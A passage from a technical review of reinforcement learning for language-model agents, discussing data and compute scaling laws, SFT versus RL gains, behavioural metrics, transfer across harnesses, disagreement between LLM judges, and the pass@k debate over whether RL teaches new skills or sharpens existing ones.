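*Klear-AgentForge* shows that RL can stop helping an agent much sooner. The team fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B on about 2.4 billion tokens of tool-use and coding data. They then ran RL separately for tool use, repository work and programming contests, and merged the parameters of the three resulting models into one model.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | τ-bench, retail | τ-bench, airline |
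|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own post-trained Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 35.7 | 12.0 |
| After SFT | 38.2 | 54.8 | 32.0 |
| After RL and merging | 39.4 | 56.7 | 41.5 |

The first row is a reference point, because the team started from the base model. On SWE-bench Verified, RL raised the score from 38.2 to 40.4, and merging then lowered it by a point. SFT therefore produced nearly all of the improvement on repository work, whereas RL contributed about half or more in T1. On the airline tasks, RL and merging added 9.5 points.

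RL probably did so little for repository work because the model began memorizing its training tasks. Reward rose slowly for about 40 steps, by which time the model had seen every task once. Reward then jumped, and performance on the validation tasks began to fall. In the ScaleRL runs, by contrast, models trained on the same problems repeatedly and kept improving on held-out ones. More RL compute is useful only while the model can still learn from its tasks, so an agent project may need to add tasks before adding GPUs.

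A developer can also use more compute when running the agent. *Klear-AgentForge* had the trained model attempt each SWE-bench task eight times and kept the attempt in which the model was most confident, as measured by its token probabilities. This raised the score from 39.4% to 45.2%, a larger gain than RL had produced, but it uses about eight times as much compute per task.

### Environments, tasks or more attempts

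*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways of adding RL data that other studies combine: more environments, more tasks, and more attempts at each task in each environment. Two environments count as different if they differ in their tools, their stored data, how they respond to actions or how they check the result. For example, a Python tool that keeps variables between calls is a different environment from one that doesn't, while a new mathematics problem is only a new task.

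The main experiments trained the base version of Qwen3-8B with GRPO to solve mathematics problems with Python. He and colleagues varied one quantity at a time over a 32-fold range, with 1,000 updates in each run and three runs per setting. They converted the success rate *p* into a loss, $L = -\ln p$, and fitted

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty,$$

where *D* is the quantity that grows, *K* is a constant and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large *D* becomes. The exponent $\alpha$ gives the rate of improvement. Each doubling of *D* multiplies the removable part of the loss by $2^{-\alpha}$. The prices below are for generating one more synthetic example of each kind.

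| What grows | Exponent | Removable loss cut by doubling it | Price of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | $4.10 |
| Model parameters | 0.30 | 19% | |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | $0.18 |
| Attempts per task and environment | 0.11 | 7% | $0.02 |

He and colleagues also estimated that, when a training set contained equal amounts of synthetic and real data, a synthetic environment was worth about 0.71 of a real one, a synthetic task 0.54 and a synthetic attempt 0.34. Too much synthetic data eventually made the agent worse than real data alone, at about nine synthetic environments per real one but only 1.4 synthetic attempts per real one. They suggest that synthetic environments work best of the three because they are programs, so running them exposes many of their faults.

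Together, the exponents, prices and discounts give a recommended way to allocate a budget. He et al. fitted this allocation on small runs with 4B and 8B models, then predicted that a 14B model with four times the largest of those budgets would succeed on 51.7% of tasks, and it succeeded on 51.3%. Spending nearly the whole budget on extra attempts gave a success rate of 42.9%.

The exponents don't fit other success rates in the same paper. In a preliminary test with the 8B model, going from 128 to 256 environments raised success from 30.4% to 31.2%, whereas the fitted law implies a rise to about 40%. In the same test, doubling the tasks added 1.1 points and doubling the attempts added 2.0, the reverse of the order in the table. He et al. claim only that the order of the exponents is general, not their values, but this test doesn't support the order either.

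A simpler experiment, which needs no fitted curve, gives better evidence that variety helps. He et al. kept the number of environments at 64 and changed only how many code repositories they came from. The agent solved 18.0% of tasks from unseen repositories when trained on 64 versions of one repository, and 26.1% when trained on eight versions of each of eight repositories. Similar changes improved agents that use apps and websites, although the website test used new tasks on familiar sites.

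This suggests spending first on new repositories, apps or sites, then on more tasks, and last on extra attempts. A new repository or app is the best use of money if it costs up to about $40, according to He and colleagues' estimate, but one with a working verifier may well cost more. Small variations on an existing environment are usually poor value, since they helped about as much as new tasks in most domains but cost 23 times as much.

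Not all the evidence favours varied environments. Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of RL tasks, and the best one used a single software environment throughout. In TMax, domain balance did not predict results. Variety may help only once the tasks are sound and suitably difficult, and He and colleagues' experiments did not vary soundness or difficulty.

### Whether the laws agree

A third study tests scaling laws outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. The usual measure, average game score, was hard to predict, so they compared every pair of trained agents on the same set of levels, recorded which scored higher on each, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

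These ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for the stronger agent to win about four levels in five. Extrapolating from runs of up to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations gave a predicted Craftax rating of 2,043 at $10^{18}$, and the best agent reached 2,088. At $10^{19}$, the prediction was 2,267 and the result was 2,186.

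| Study | What grows | What the law predicts | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | RL compute | Success rate | Rises in an S-shape to a ceiling |
| He and colleagues | Environments, tasks, attempts or parameters | Negative logarithm of the success rate | Falls to a floor as a power law |
| Zheng and colleagues | Total training compute | Elo rating | Straight line against the logarithm of compute |

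Under all of these laws, each further improvement takes more resources than the last. The first two also have a similar form at high compute, where the formula from Khatri and colleagues simplifies to $R_C \approx A - k/C^{B}$, with *k* a constant. The remaining gap to the ceiling $A$ then shrinks as a power law, as in He and colleagues' formula. The Elo law has no ceiling, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the other two, because a rating can keep rising as long as each agent beats the one before it, while a success rate can't exceed 100%.

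The steepness of 1.70 and the exponent of 0.26 aren't interchangeable, because the first describes the effect of more training on the same problems and the second describes the effect of more distinct tasks with the number of updates held constant. When Khatri and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 with a fixed batch size, the ceiling stayed between 58.5% and 61.0%. This matches the finding by He and colleagues that extra attempts were the least useful kind of data.

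The two newer studies differ on how much to enlarge the model as compute grows. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 2.7 times as large in Zheng and colleagues' results and about 1.8 times as large in He and colleagues'. This may be because a network that starts with no knowledge of a game needs extra capacity more than a language model that already knows how to program.

### Model size and earlier training

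Two projects used the same demonstrations to train Qwen 3 models of different sizes. The table gives scores before and after SFT. For *Klear-AgentForge*, the "before" scores again come from Alibaba's post-trained models.

| Project | Benchmark | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-Agent | SWE-bench Verified | 13.2 → 38.9 | 29.1 → 54.0 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.2 → 10.9 | 7.5 → 26.2 |
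| *Klear-AgentForge* | SWE-bench Verified | 8.0 → 38.2 | 23.0 → 55.2 |
| *Klear-AgentForge* | τ-bench, retail | 35.7 → 54.8 | 40.0 → 59.8 |
| *Klear-AgentForge* | τ-bench, airline | 12.0 → 32.0 | 20.0 → 37.5 |

In every row, the 8B model after training beats the 32B model before training. Training can make up for a fourfold difference in size, at least when the larger model has had little training on agent tasks. With the same training, the 32B model still scores higher than the 8B model. Its lead tripled on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed much less on the other tests.

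*Klear-AgentForge* concludes that small models gain more from SFT. This is true proportionally, since the 8B model's SWE-bench score nearly quintupled while the 32B model's more than doubled. In absolute points, the 32B model gained slightly more on two of the three tests.

Size matters less when comparing models from different generations. In the TMax results given earlier, Qwen 3.5 2B and Qwen 3 8B both scored about 18% on Terminal-Bench Lite after training, although the older model was four times as large and had also received SFT. Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B are almost the same size, but their scores were 44 points apart before training and 48 points apart afterwards. Alibaba's earlier training must explain most of that gap. Size still matters among models with a similar history, since Qwen 3.5 9B was far ahead of Qwen 3.5 2B from the start.

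Ivison and colleagues report that the recipe works for models with up to 27B parameters, but stronger models leave less room for improvement. Qwen 3.6 27B already solved 74.2% of Terminal-Bench Lite before any further training. Small gains are also hard to detect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 9B scores have standard errors of about 1.8 points, so a gain of less than about five points could be chance.

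A model's earlier training can also limit what it gains from SFT. *Klear-AgentForge* applied its SFT data to a version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek's model, and almost all of its scores fell to zero. The model reasoned for so long before calling a tool that it used up its limit of 64,000 tokens without finishing the task. The model that reached 38.2% on SWE-bench Verified was the same size and was trained on the same data.

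### RL on models that have already had a lot of it

The strongest open-weight models have already been through far more RL than any model in these studies. Other companies that have trained them further report that they still improve, though the evidence consists of the companies' own figures. Cognition reported improvements when it trained SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7 and SWE-2 from Kimi K3. SWE-2 scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 4.5 points higher than K3.

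That gain removes more than a third of K3's failures, but it is small compared with the gains in the tables above and amounts to only four tasks out of 89. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 points, so this benchmark alone can't show that SWE-2 is better.

Paper Instruments' average gain of 4.1 points over GLM-5.3 Flash is less likely to be chance, since all six of its benchmark scores rose.

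We can't tell from these figures what the extra RL taught. A company can gain by training the model on kinds of work that the original developer neglected, or by familiarizing it with the company's own harness. Both are useful to the company's customers, but neither means that the same RL would have kept improving the original model on the original tasks. To test that, a developer would have to continue the first training run and plot a curve like the one for ScaleRL. The makers of these models have not published such a curve.

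### Sudden skills and all-or-nothing scores

Agents sometimes appear to acquire a skill suddenly, with a score that stays near zero and then climbs quickly. The way a benchmark counts successes can produce this pattern even when the agent improves steadily. For example, if an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right and has the same chance of success on each, a steady rise in that chance can produce a sudden rise in the score.

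| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who sees only the right-hand column might conclude that the agent learned the task somewhere between the second row and the last. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, so the rise is less steep, but the effect remains whenever one uncorrected error fails the whole task.

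When rStar2-Agent began RL, it scored zero on AIME 2025 but could already solve more than half of an easier set of problems. AIME was too hard to measure the skill it had, so its rise to 69.8% during RL is not evidence of a new ability. The ScaleRL curves are also gradual. With a steepness of 1.70, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about 13 times as much compute.

Some changes in behaviour really are abrupt. In the *ParaVT* experiments described earlier, the model stopped calling tools within seven training steps. Scoring can't explain that drop, because tool calls are counted whether or not the model passes the whole task.

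A smooth overall score can also hide changes in an agent's individual skills. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that agents first learned to fight enemies and made almost no progress at entering the dungeon. With three times the compute, they learned to enter it and largely stopped fighting. For a while, a smaller network did better than a larger one, probably because the agent was replacing one skill with another and did not need room for both. The overall trend in Elo ratings did not show this shift between skills.

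The scaling studies of language-model agents report success rates and rewards but don't plot planning, tool use and self-correction separately as training grows, so they can't show whether any of these appears suddenly. A developer can check by saving regular checkpoints and measuring each behaviour directly, for example by counting how often the agent fixes a failed command.

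## Checking planning, tool use and self-correction after training

Counting how often an agent fixes a failed command can mislead. In the invented results below, training raises the success rate by 11 points, yet the agent succeeds less often after a failed command.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with no failed command | 40, of which 30 succeed | 70, of which 56 succeed |
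| Attempts with a failed command | 60, of which 24 succeed | 30, of which 9 succeed |
| Overall success rate | 54% | 65% |
| Success rate after a failed command | 40% | 30% |

The agent improved mostly by making fewer errors. If it now fixes a smaller share of its errors, it has not necessarily become worse at fixing them, because training may have removed the easy errors and left the harder ones. A benchmark gives only the overall success rate, so to find out which behaviour changed, a developer has to define each behaviour and look for it in the trajectories.

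### Definitions that a program can apply

*OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines such measures for agents that use everyday services like email and helpdesk software. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) defines 12 for command-line agents. The table groups the most relevant measures by behaviour.

| Behaviour | Yu, Peng and colleagues | Yao, Pang and colleagues |
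|---|---|---|
| Planning | On tasks that need at least three services, the share of attempts that use every one of them | The share of commands that only inspect files or settings before the agent changes anything |
| Tool use | The share of attempts that do not end because of a malformed tool call | The number of different commands divided by the total number of commands |
| Recovery | Among attempts with a failed command, the share that still solve the task | Among failed commands, the share that the agent follows with a substantially different command |
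| Checking | The share of changes after which the agent reads the same service again | Whether any of the last three commands before finishing only inspects something |
| Efficiency | The fewest steps in any successful attempt at the task, divided by the agent's own number of steps | The share of commands that nearly repeat an earlier one |

Neither set directly measures how much of a plan the agent completes. Checking whether the agent used every required service is a rough substitute, since an agent gets full credit even if it uses them in the wrong order. A stricter measure would count the steps in the agent's stated plan that it later carried out. In the `orders.csv` example from the first section, the agent planned three steps and completed all three.

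The two definitions of recovery can give different results for the same attempt. In that example, the agent's script failed because it used the wrong separator, and the agent ran it again with the right one. Yu, Peng and colleagues would count this as recovery because the agent went on to solve the task. Yao, Pang and colleagues treat two commands as near-duplicates if at least 80% of the distinct words across both appear in each. If the script had 20 different words and the agent replaced one, the two versions would share 19 of 21 words, or about 90%, so the correct repair would count as repetition.

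The rule for checking also fails here. The agent wrote its answer and displayed the file in a single command, `echo 412 > answer.txt; cat answer.txt`. Because that command also writes to a file, it doesn't count as an inspection. The two commands before it don't count either, because they were scripts. Developers should read some of the classified trajectories before relying on rules like these.

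### What SFT and RL each added on ClawEval

Yu, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with about three billion active parameters. They used SFT on 892 successful trajectories from a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, and then RL with GRPO on 343 synthetic tasks. The RL ran for 100 steps and took 48 hours on eight B200 GPUs. They trained the agent in four harnesses: a simple ReAct loop, OpenAI's Codex, the personal-assistant harness OpenClaw, and ZeroClaw, a lighter harness related to OpenClaw.

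Each checkpoint attempted every task in ClawEval, a benchmark of everyday tool use, three times, with the ReAct loop as the harness. Subtracting pass^3 from pass@3 gives the share of tasks the agent solved in one or two of the three attempts.

| Share of tasks | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in all three attempts (pass^3) | 14.3% | 21.7% | 31.7% |
| Solved in one or two attempts | 25.5% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
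| Never solved | 60.2% | 47.9% | 44.1% |
| Solved at least once (pass@3) | 39.8% | 52.1% | 55.9% |

SFT raised pass@3 by 12.3 points and pass^3 by 7.4, while RL raised pass@3 by 3.8 points and pass^3 by 10.0. In this harness, SFT did more to widen the range of tasks the agent could solve, and RL did more to make it reliable.

The pattern does not hold in every harness, as the pass@3 scores show.

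| Harness | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 39.8 | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| ZeroClaw | 44.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| OpenClaw | 19.3 | 24.2 | 27.8 |
| Codex | 18.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |

In ZeroClaw, almost all of the gain in pass@3 came from SFT. In Codex, RL added 16.1 points, nearly as much as the 16.8 from SFT. One possible reason is that a malformed tool call can end a Codex session, so RL could let the model solve additional tasks just by making its calls valid.

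Three attempts are also too few to show whether an agent can solve a task at all. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all three 73% of the time. Raising that chance to 50% would increase its expected pass@3 from 27% to 88%, even though the agent could already solve the task sometimes. The next section discusses tests with many more attempts.

### Better tool choice, but weak recovery

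Yu, Peng and colleagues compared 100 ClawEval trajectories from the SFT checkpoint with 100 from the RL checkpoint to see how RL had changed the agent's behaviour. In ZeroClaw, generic shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all tool calls, as the agent used the tools built for each service more often. The share also fell among successful attempts, from 13.2% to 5.6%, so the drop wasn't only due to the RL checkpoint having fewer failed attempts, which rely more on the shell.

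Yu, Peng and colleagues measured the other behaviours in Codex. After RL, the agent more often read back its own changes, used every service a task required, and solved tasks despite a failed command. Recovery from failed commands was still the weakest of the five measures in the table above. They suggest that RL alone may not be enough to teach recovery, which may need dedicated training data.

The definition of recovery may explain part of this weakness. An attempt counts as a recovery only if the agent solves the whole task, and after RL it solved 32.5% of ClawEval tasks on an average attempt in Codex. An agent could fix every failed command and still score poorly because of an unrelated mistake later. Of the other measures, only efficiency depends on solving the task, because it covers only solved tasks.

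The model could also have learned less because the training program discarded attempts that timed out or crashed. Golubev and colleagues warned that this can remove the penalty for getting stuck.

A sample of 100 trajectories per checkpoint can reveal only large changes. For a behaviour that appears in about half of attempts, the standard error is 5 percentage points at each checkpoint and about 7 for the difference between two checkpoints, so a change of less than about 14 points could be chance. Recovery is even harder to measure because only attempts with a failed command count.

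### A behaviour that predicts success may not cause it

Yao, Pang and colleagues trained two of the behaviours directly. They first used a statistic called AUC to measure how well each behaviour predicted whether an attempt would succeed. AUC is the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Behaviour | AUC | Linked to |
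|---|---|---|
| Checking before finishing | 0.632 | Success |
| Repeating commands | 0.631 | Failure |
| Using a variety of commands | 0.615 | Success |
| Inspecting before acting | 0.596 | Success |
| Changing approach after an error | 0.531 | Success |
| All 12 behaviours together | 0.735 | |

One later RL run rewarded checking before finishing, and another penalized repetition. Each changed the behaviour it targeted, but only the repetition penalty clearly improved benchmark scores. The paper concludes that checking is associated with success but does not directly cause it.

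That conclusion may be too broad. An agent could earn the reward by listing a folder before it finished, without looking at its answer. Rewarding agents for following this rule didn't help in the experiment, but rewarding checks that could reveal a mistake might have worked better.

Unlike the measure of repetition, the penalty counts a turn as repetitive only if both its command and its output closely resemble those of an earlier turn. The repaired `orders.csv` script would not be penalized, because the first run returned an error and the second returned 412. For each repetitive turn, the program subtracts 0.05 from the advantage of every token the model wrote in that turn. This discourages the repetition without penalizing the rest of the attempt.

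The penalty is one part of River, the recipe that inspired the TMax repairs. River starts with SFT on about 78,000 demonstrations from the OpenThoughts project. It then runs RL on about 3,500 tasks from the original TMax set, chosen because GPT-5.4 found no fault in them and solved each at least once in two attempts.

Qwen3-8B averaged 5.7 on four command-line benchmarks before training, 12.5 after SFT and 19.4 after RL. When RL used 3,500 randomly chosen TMax tasks instead of the filtered tasks, the average was 17.7, so most of the gain from RL did not depend on filtering.

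### Whether SFT teaches skills and RL teaches behaviour

Yao, Pang and colleagues offer a general explanation for results like these. They propose that pretraining and SFT give the model skills, such as running a test suite or installing a package, and that RL mainly changes the higher-level behaviour that determines when the model uses each skill.

GPT-5.4 recorded which of 60 skills appeared in the agent's attempts at 589 tasks, before and after RL. Skills that were rare before RL mostly stayed rare, and skills that tended to appear together still did, with a correlation of 0.83 between before and after. There was much more change in which tasks drew on similar sets of skills, where the correlation was 0.27.

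These two correlations are hard to compare because the first uses patterns across all 589 tasks, while the second depends on the skills in individual attempts, which can vary by chance even when the model stays the same. Running the SFT checkpoint twice and comparing the runs would show how much of the change came from RL.

Behaviours also predicted success better than skills did. The AUC for all 12 behaviours rose from 0.64 after SFT to 0.74 after RL, while the AUC for skills stayed near 0.55. This is consistent with the paper's account. But a program measured the behaviours while a language model labelled the skills, and errors in those labels would make skills look less important than they are. The higher AUC shows that behaviours separated successes from failures more clearly after RL, but not that good behaviours became more common.

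A comparison of training data gives more direct support. Two copies of the model were fine-tuned, one on a narrow set of demonstrations and the other on a broad set, each with about 13,600 trajectories. They scored about the same after SFT, but the one trained on the broad set did clearly better after RL. The narrow set contained almost no examples of running code or installing software, so RL may have had fewer skills to build on.

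### Improvement on tasks outside the training set

If RL teaches general behaviour, the agent should also improve on kinds of tasks it did not train on. Yao, Pang and colleagues tested this by limiting RL to some of eight skill areas, then evaluating the agent on held-out tasks from all eight.

| Training | All held-out tasks | Data tasks | Numerical tasks | Security tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
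| SFT only | 32.3% | 29.2% | 45.5% | 21.9% |
| RL on debugging and systems only | 49.2% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 46.9% |
| RL on all eight areas | 53.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 40.6% |

Training on about 800 tasks from two areas produced more than three quarters of the overall gain from training on all eight. The agent's behaviour changed in the untrained areas too. But all the tasks came from the TMax generator, so some of the improvement could be due to familiarity with the style of its instructions and tests.

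TMax-9B gives evidence from more distant tasks. Because it had no further SFT, any improvement over Qwen 3.5 9B came from RL. Ivison and colleagues found that its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Its score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests rose from 72.2% to 93.3% when the model could use the command line.

The AIME result probably reflects better tool use as well as any improvement in reasoning. Unlike the original model, the trained model worked out how to use the command line for geometry problems. Access to tools had raised the original model's score by only about five points, from 67.5%. Ivison and colleagues report no score without tools for the trained model, so we can't tell how much its reasoning improved.

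The MCPAtlas benchmark tests how well models use unfamiliar tools. The model that Yu, Peng and colleagues trained scored 12.4% before training, 23.6% after SFT and 28.1% after RL. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain from RL amounts to four tasks, and the evidence that SFT helped with new tools is stronger than the evidence that RL did.

### Gains shrink in an unfamiliar harness

Ivison and colleagues also tested TMax-9B on Terminal-Bench Lite in three harnesses that they had not used for training.

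| Harness | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax's own (used in training) | 49.4 | 65.6 | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0 | 42.7 | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9 | 57.8 | 12.9 |
| Terminus-2 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 8.2 |

Every gain is more than twice its standard error, so the agent learned more than the conventions of one harness. But mini-SWE-agent is a weak test of transfer, because TMax's own harness is a modified version of it. In Terminus-2, which requires raw keystrokes, the agent kept only half of the original gain.

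Yu, Peng and colleagues found a steeper drop. They trained one model only in ZeroClaw and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex, using the same tasks and recipe. The table gives success rates for single attempts on ClawEval.

| Training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

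The model trained only in ZeroClaw gained 13.5 points there but less than five in either OpenClaw or Codex. This is probably because ZeroClaw offered ClawEval's services as ordinary tools, while in the other two harnesses the agent had to read an instruction file and call each service through the shell. Training in all three harnesses helped most in Codex and also slightly improved the score in ZeroClaw.

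*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, describes how a model can depend on the order in which its harness presents past actions, on prompts that tell it when to reflect or stop, or on one format for tool calls. A model that has always received a prompt to reflect may fail to plan in a harness that never sends one.

Removing part of a harness after training can show whether the agent depends on it. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a teacher model improved the harness's tools and automatic checks while a 9B coding agent trained with them. Removing those tools and checks after training lowered the agent's score by up to 7.7 points. The harness had also supplied written advice on how to repair code, which the agent had apparently learned, because the gains from it remained after the advice was removed.

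Other results on coding agents also suggest caution. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that RL in four harnesses raised the average success rate by less than one point over SFT, while the best and worst harnesses were 7.1 points apart. *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that gains on SWE-bench Verified varied between three harnesses but could not isolate the cause. By contrast, *DCAS* (2026) found that SFT on trajectories with explicit plans from one harness also helped in harnesses the model had never used, though the study's design only partly supports crediting the planning.

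Most of these results show some transfer, but a score from the training harness can greatly overstate the improvement in other harnesses. The drop seems largest when the new harness changes how the agent calls its tools.

### The weakness of language-model judges

Programs can count failed commands, but they can't easily determine whether an action carried out a step of the plan or whether a check was meaningful. Developers often use a language model to judge both, and different models can give very different results.

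Yao, Pang and colleagues measured this disagreement when they audited the TMax tasks. GPT-5.4 gave each task one of eight labels, and Claude Opus 4.8 then labelled 120 of the tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's labels. The two models chose the same label for only 22.5% of them. They agreed on whether a task had any fault in 83.3% of cases, but that figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

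| | Claude found no fault | Claude found a fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 found no fault | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 found a fault | 11 | 94 |

Both models found faults in most of the sample, so they would often agree by chance. Two judges labelling at random, but at the same overall rates, would agree about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.833 - 0.769}{1 - 0.769} \approx 0.28,$$

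where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample contained equal numbers of each GPT-5.4 label, so the figure could differ for the whole set.

Changing the judge can also change the overall result. GPT-5.4 found no fault in 35.8% of the original TMax tasks. When Ivison and colleagues used GPT 5.6 Sol with almost the same labels, it found no fault in 7.7%. A developer who used one judge before training and another after it could mistake a difference of this size for a change in the agent.

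These judges assessed tasks, so their agreement may be higher or lower on trajectories. A developer can reduce the risk of unreliable judgments by using the same judge for every checkpoint, hiding which checkpoint produced each trajectory, and asking narrow questions. The answer to "Which later command completed step 2?" is easier to verify than the answer to "How good was the planning?" Someone should also label a sample by hand and calculate how much the judge agrees with those labels beyond chance.

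### A minimal test plan

A useful test compares the starting model, the SFT checkpoint and the final agent under identical conditions. Running all three on 100 held-out tasks, with three attempts per task in each of three harnesses, takes 2,700 attempts, about as many as in the sampling run recommended before training. At least some of the tasks should come from a source the developer did not use for training.

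| What to vary | Minimum test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Include at least one kind of work absent from training | Whether the agent learned more than the training tasks |
| Tools | Rename familiar tools, and add one that the agent has to learn from its description | Whether it reads descriptions or repeats memorized calls |
| Harness | Use the training harness, a similar one and one with a different tool format | How much of the gain depends on the harness |

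For each harness, the developer should report pass@3 and pass^3 alongside the behavioural measures. If the 300 attempts per checkpoint were independent, a change of about eight percentage points in the rate of a common behaviour would be distinguishable from chance. Repeated attempts at the same task are often similar, so the change needs to be somewhat larger.

Ordinary attempts still leave the problem in the first table of this section, where the two checkpoints faced different errors. A developer can solve it by creating the same situation for both:

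- **Recovery:** Take another model's attempt, stop it just after a failed command, and have each checkpoint continue from there. Record whether it fixes that error separately from whether it solves the task.
- **Checking:** Make a tool report success while saving the wrong value. An agent that checks its work properly should notice the value and correct it.
- **Planning:** Remove a necessary step from the agent's plan and see whether its actions change. If they don't, the written plan may have little influence on what the agent does.
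- **Tool choice:** Disable the agent's usual tool on tasks where another would work, and record whether it switches or keeps calling the disabled one.

Fifty cases of each kind would add 600 short runs across the three checkpoints. If the final agent does better in these tests but its gain disappears in an unfamiliar harness, the next step is to train in more than one harness. If its overall score rises but it still can't fix the planted errors, the developer should add demonstrations of recovery or RL tasks that begin just after a failure.

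## Judging whether reinforcement learning taught the skill or only surfaced it

If an agent fails a task three times before RL and solves it every time afterwards, RL may have taught it to do something it could not do before, which researchers call expansion. RL may also have made the agent more likely to produce a solution that the starting model would have found once in fifty attempts, which they call sharpening.

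The difference affects what a developer should do when progress stops. If RL mostly sharpens skills the model already has, the starting model and the demonstrations limit what the agent can achieve, so the developer should change those. If RL adds new skills, more or better RL could raise the limit.

### The pass@k test

The usual test compares pass@k before and after RL, with *k* in the tens or hundreds. In the invented example below, a model attempts two tasks.

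| | Success rate on task A | Success rate on task B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

RL nearly doubles single-attempt accuracy. But after RL, the model usually fails to solve task B within 256 attempts, though the starting model would almost certainly have solved it.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models on mathematics, programming and visual problems, all without tools. The RL models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B starting model led its RL version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems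 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the starting model had answered 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. For the RL model, it was 23 out of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer must pass tests.

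Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model limits what RL can achieve. They found that SFT on a stronger model's reasoning overcame this limit, raising pass@k well above the starting model's at every *k* they tested. Their evidence that the RL model's solutions already existed in the starting model is weaker. Part of it is a check, on only two problems, that the starting model gives those solutions a high probability. They also say that interacting with an environment over many turns might overcome the limit, so they don't claim to have settled the question for agents.

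### Replies from mathematics

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that SFT causes the sharpening. They trained a 1B model from scratch and applied different kinds of further training to checkpoints saved along the way. RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they first ran SFT on the same questions, it raised pass@32 a great deal, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

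This can't fully explain the earlier result, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had also gone straight to RL. The number of attempts may matter more, since the curves in Yue's study often crossed beyond *k* = 32, where Bansal and colleagues stopped. Bansal's 1B model was also much weaker, so it had more room to improve at every *k*.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) accept that plain RL has a limit and try to move it in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails, so it can't use the problems that would extend the model's range. They used 256 attempts per problem to find those at the edge of a model's range. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 such problems, half of them never solved, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions, and then ran RL. Over five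 starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas plain RL lowered it by 0.5.

That result is promising for the two-stage recipe, but it may be due to the teacher's solutions. The main comparison covers the starting model, plain RL and the full method, so it doesn't separate what the demonstrations added from what RL added. Cai and colleagues also cite studies in which longer RL widened a model's range, so the disagreement over plain RL remains unsettled.

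Small replications add little evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the curves also crossed for a Qwen3-14B model and calls RL's effect pure sharpening. But the test had only 30 problems, so RL's lead of about 4.8 points before the crossing amounts to between one and two problems.

### Limiting attempts and searches separately

An agent can use extra computation either to make more attempts or to go further within one. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures both with PASS@(*k*,*T*), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most *T* rounds of tool use. The paper estimates this chance with the usual pass@k formula, applied separately for each value of *T*. When *T* = 0, the model has no tools and must answer from memory.

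To answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", the agent has to search for the film, read the director's name, and then search for that person. It can't write the second query until it has read the first result, so many attempts with one search each are no real substitute for two searches in a row.

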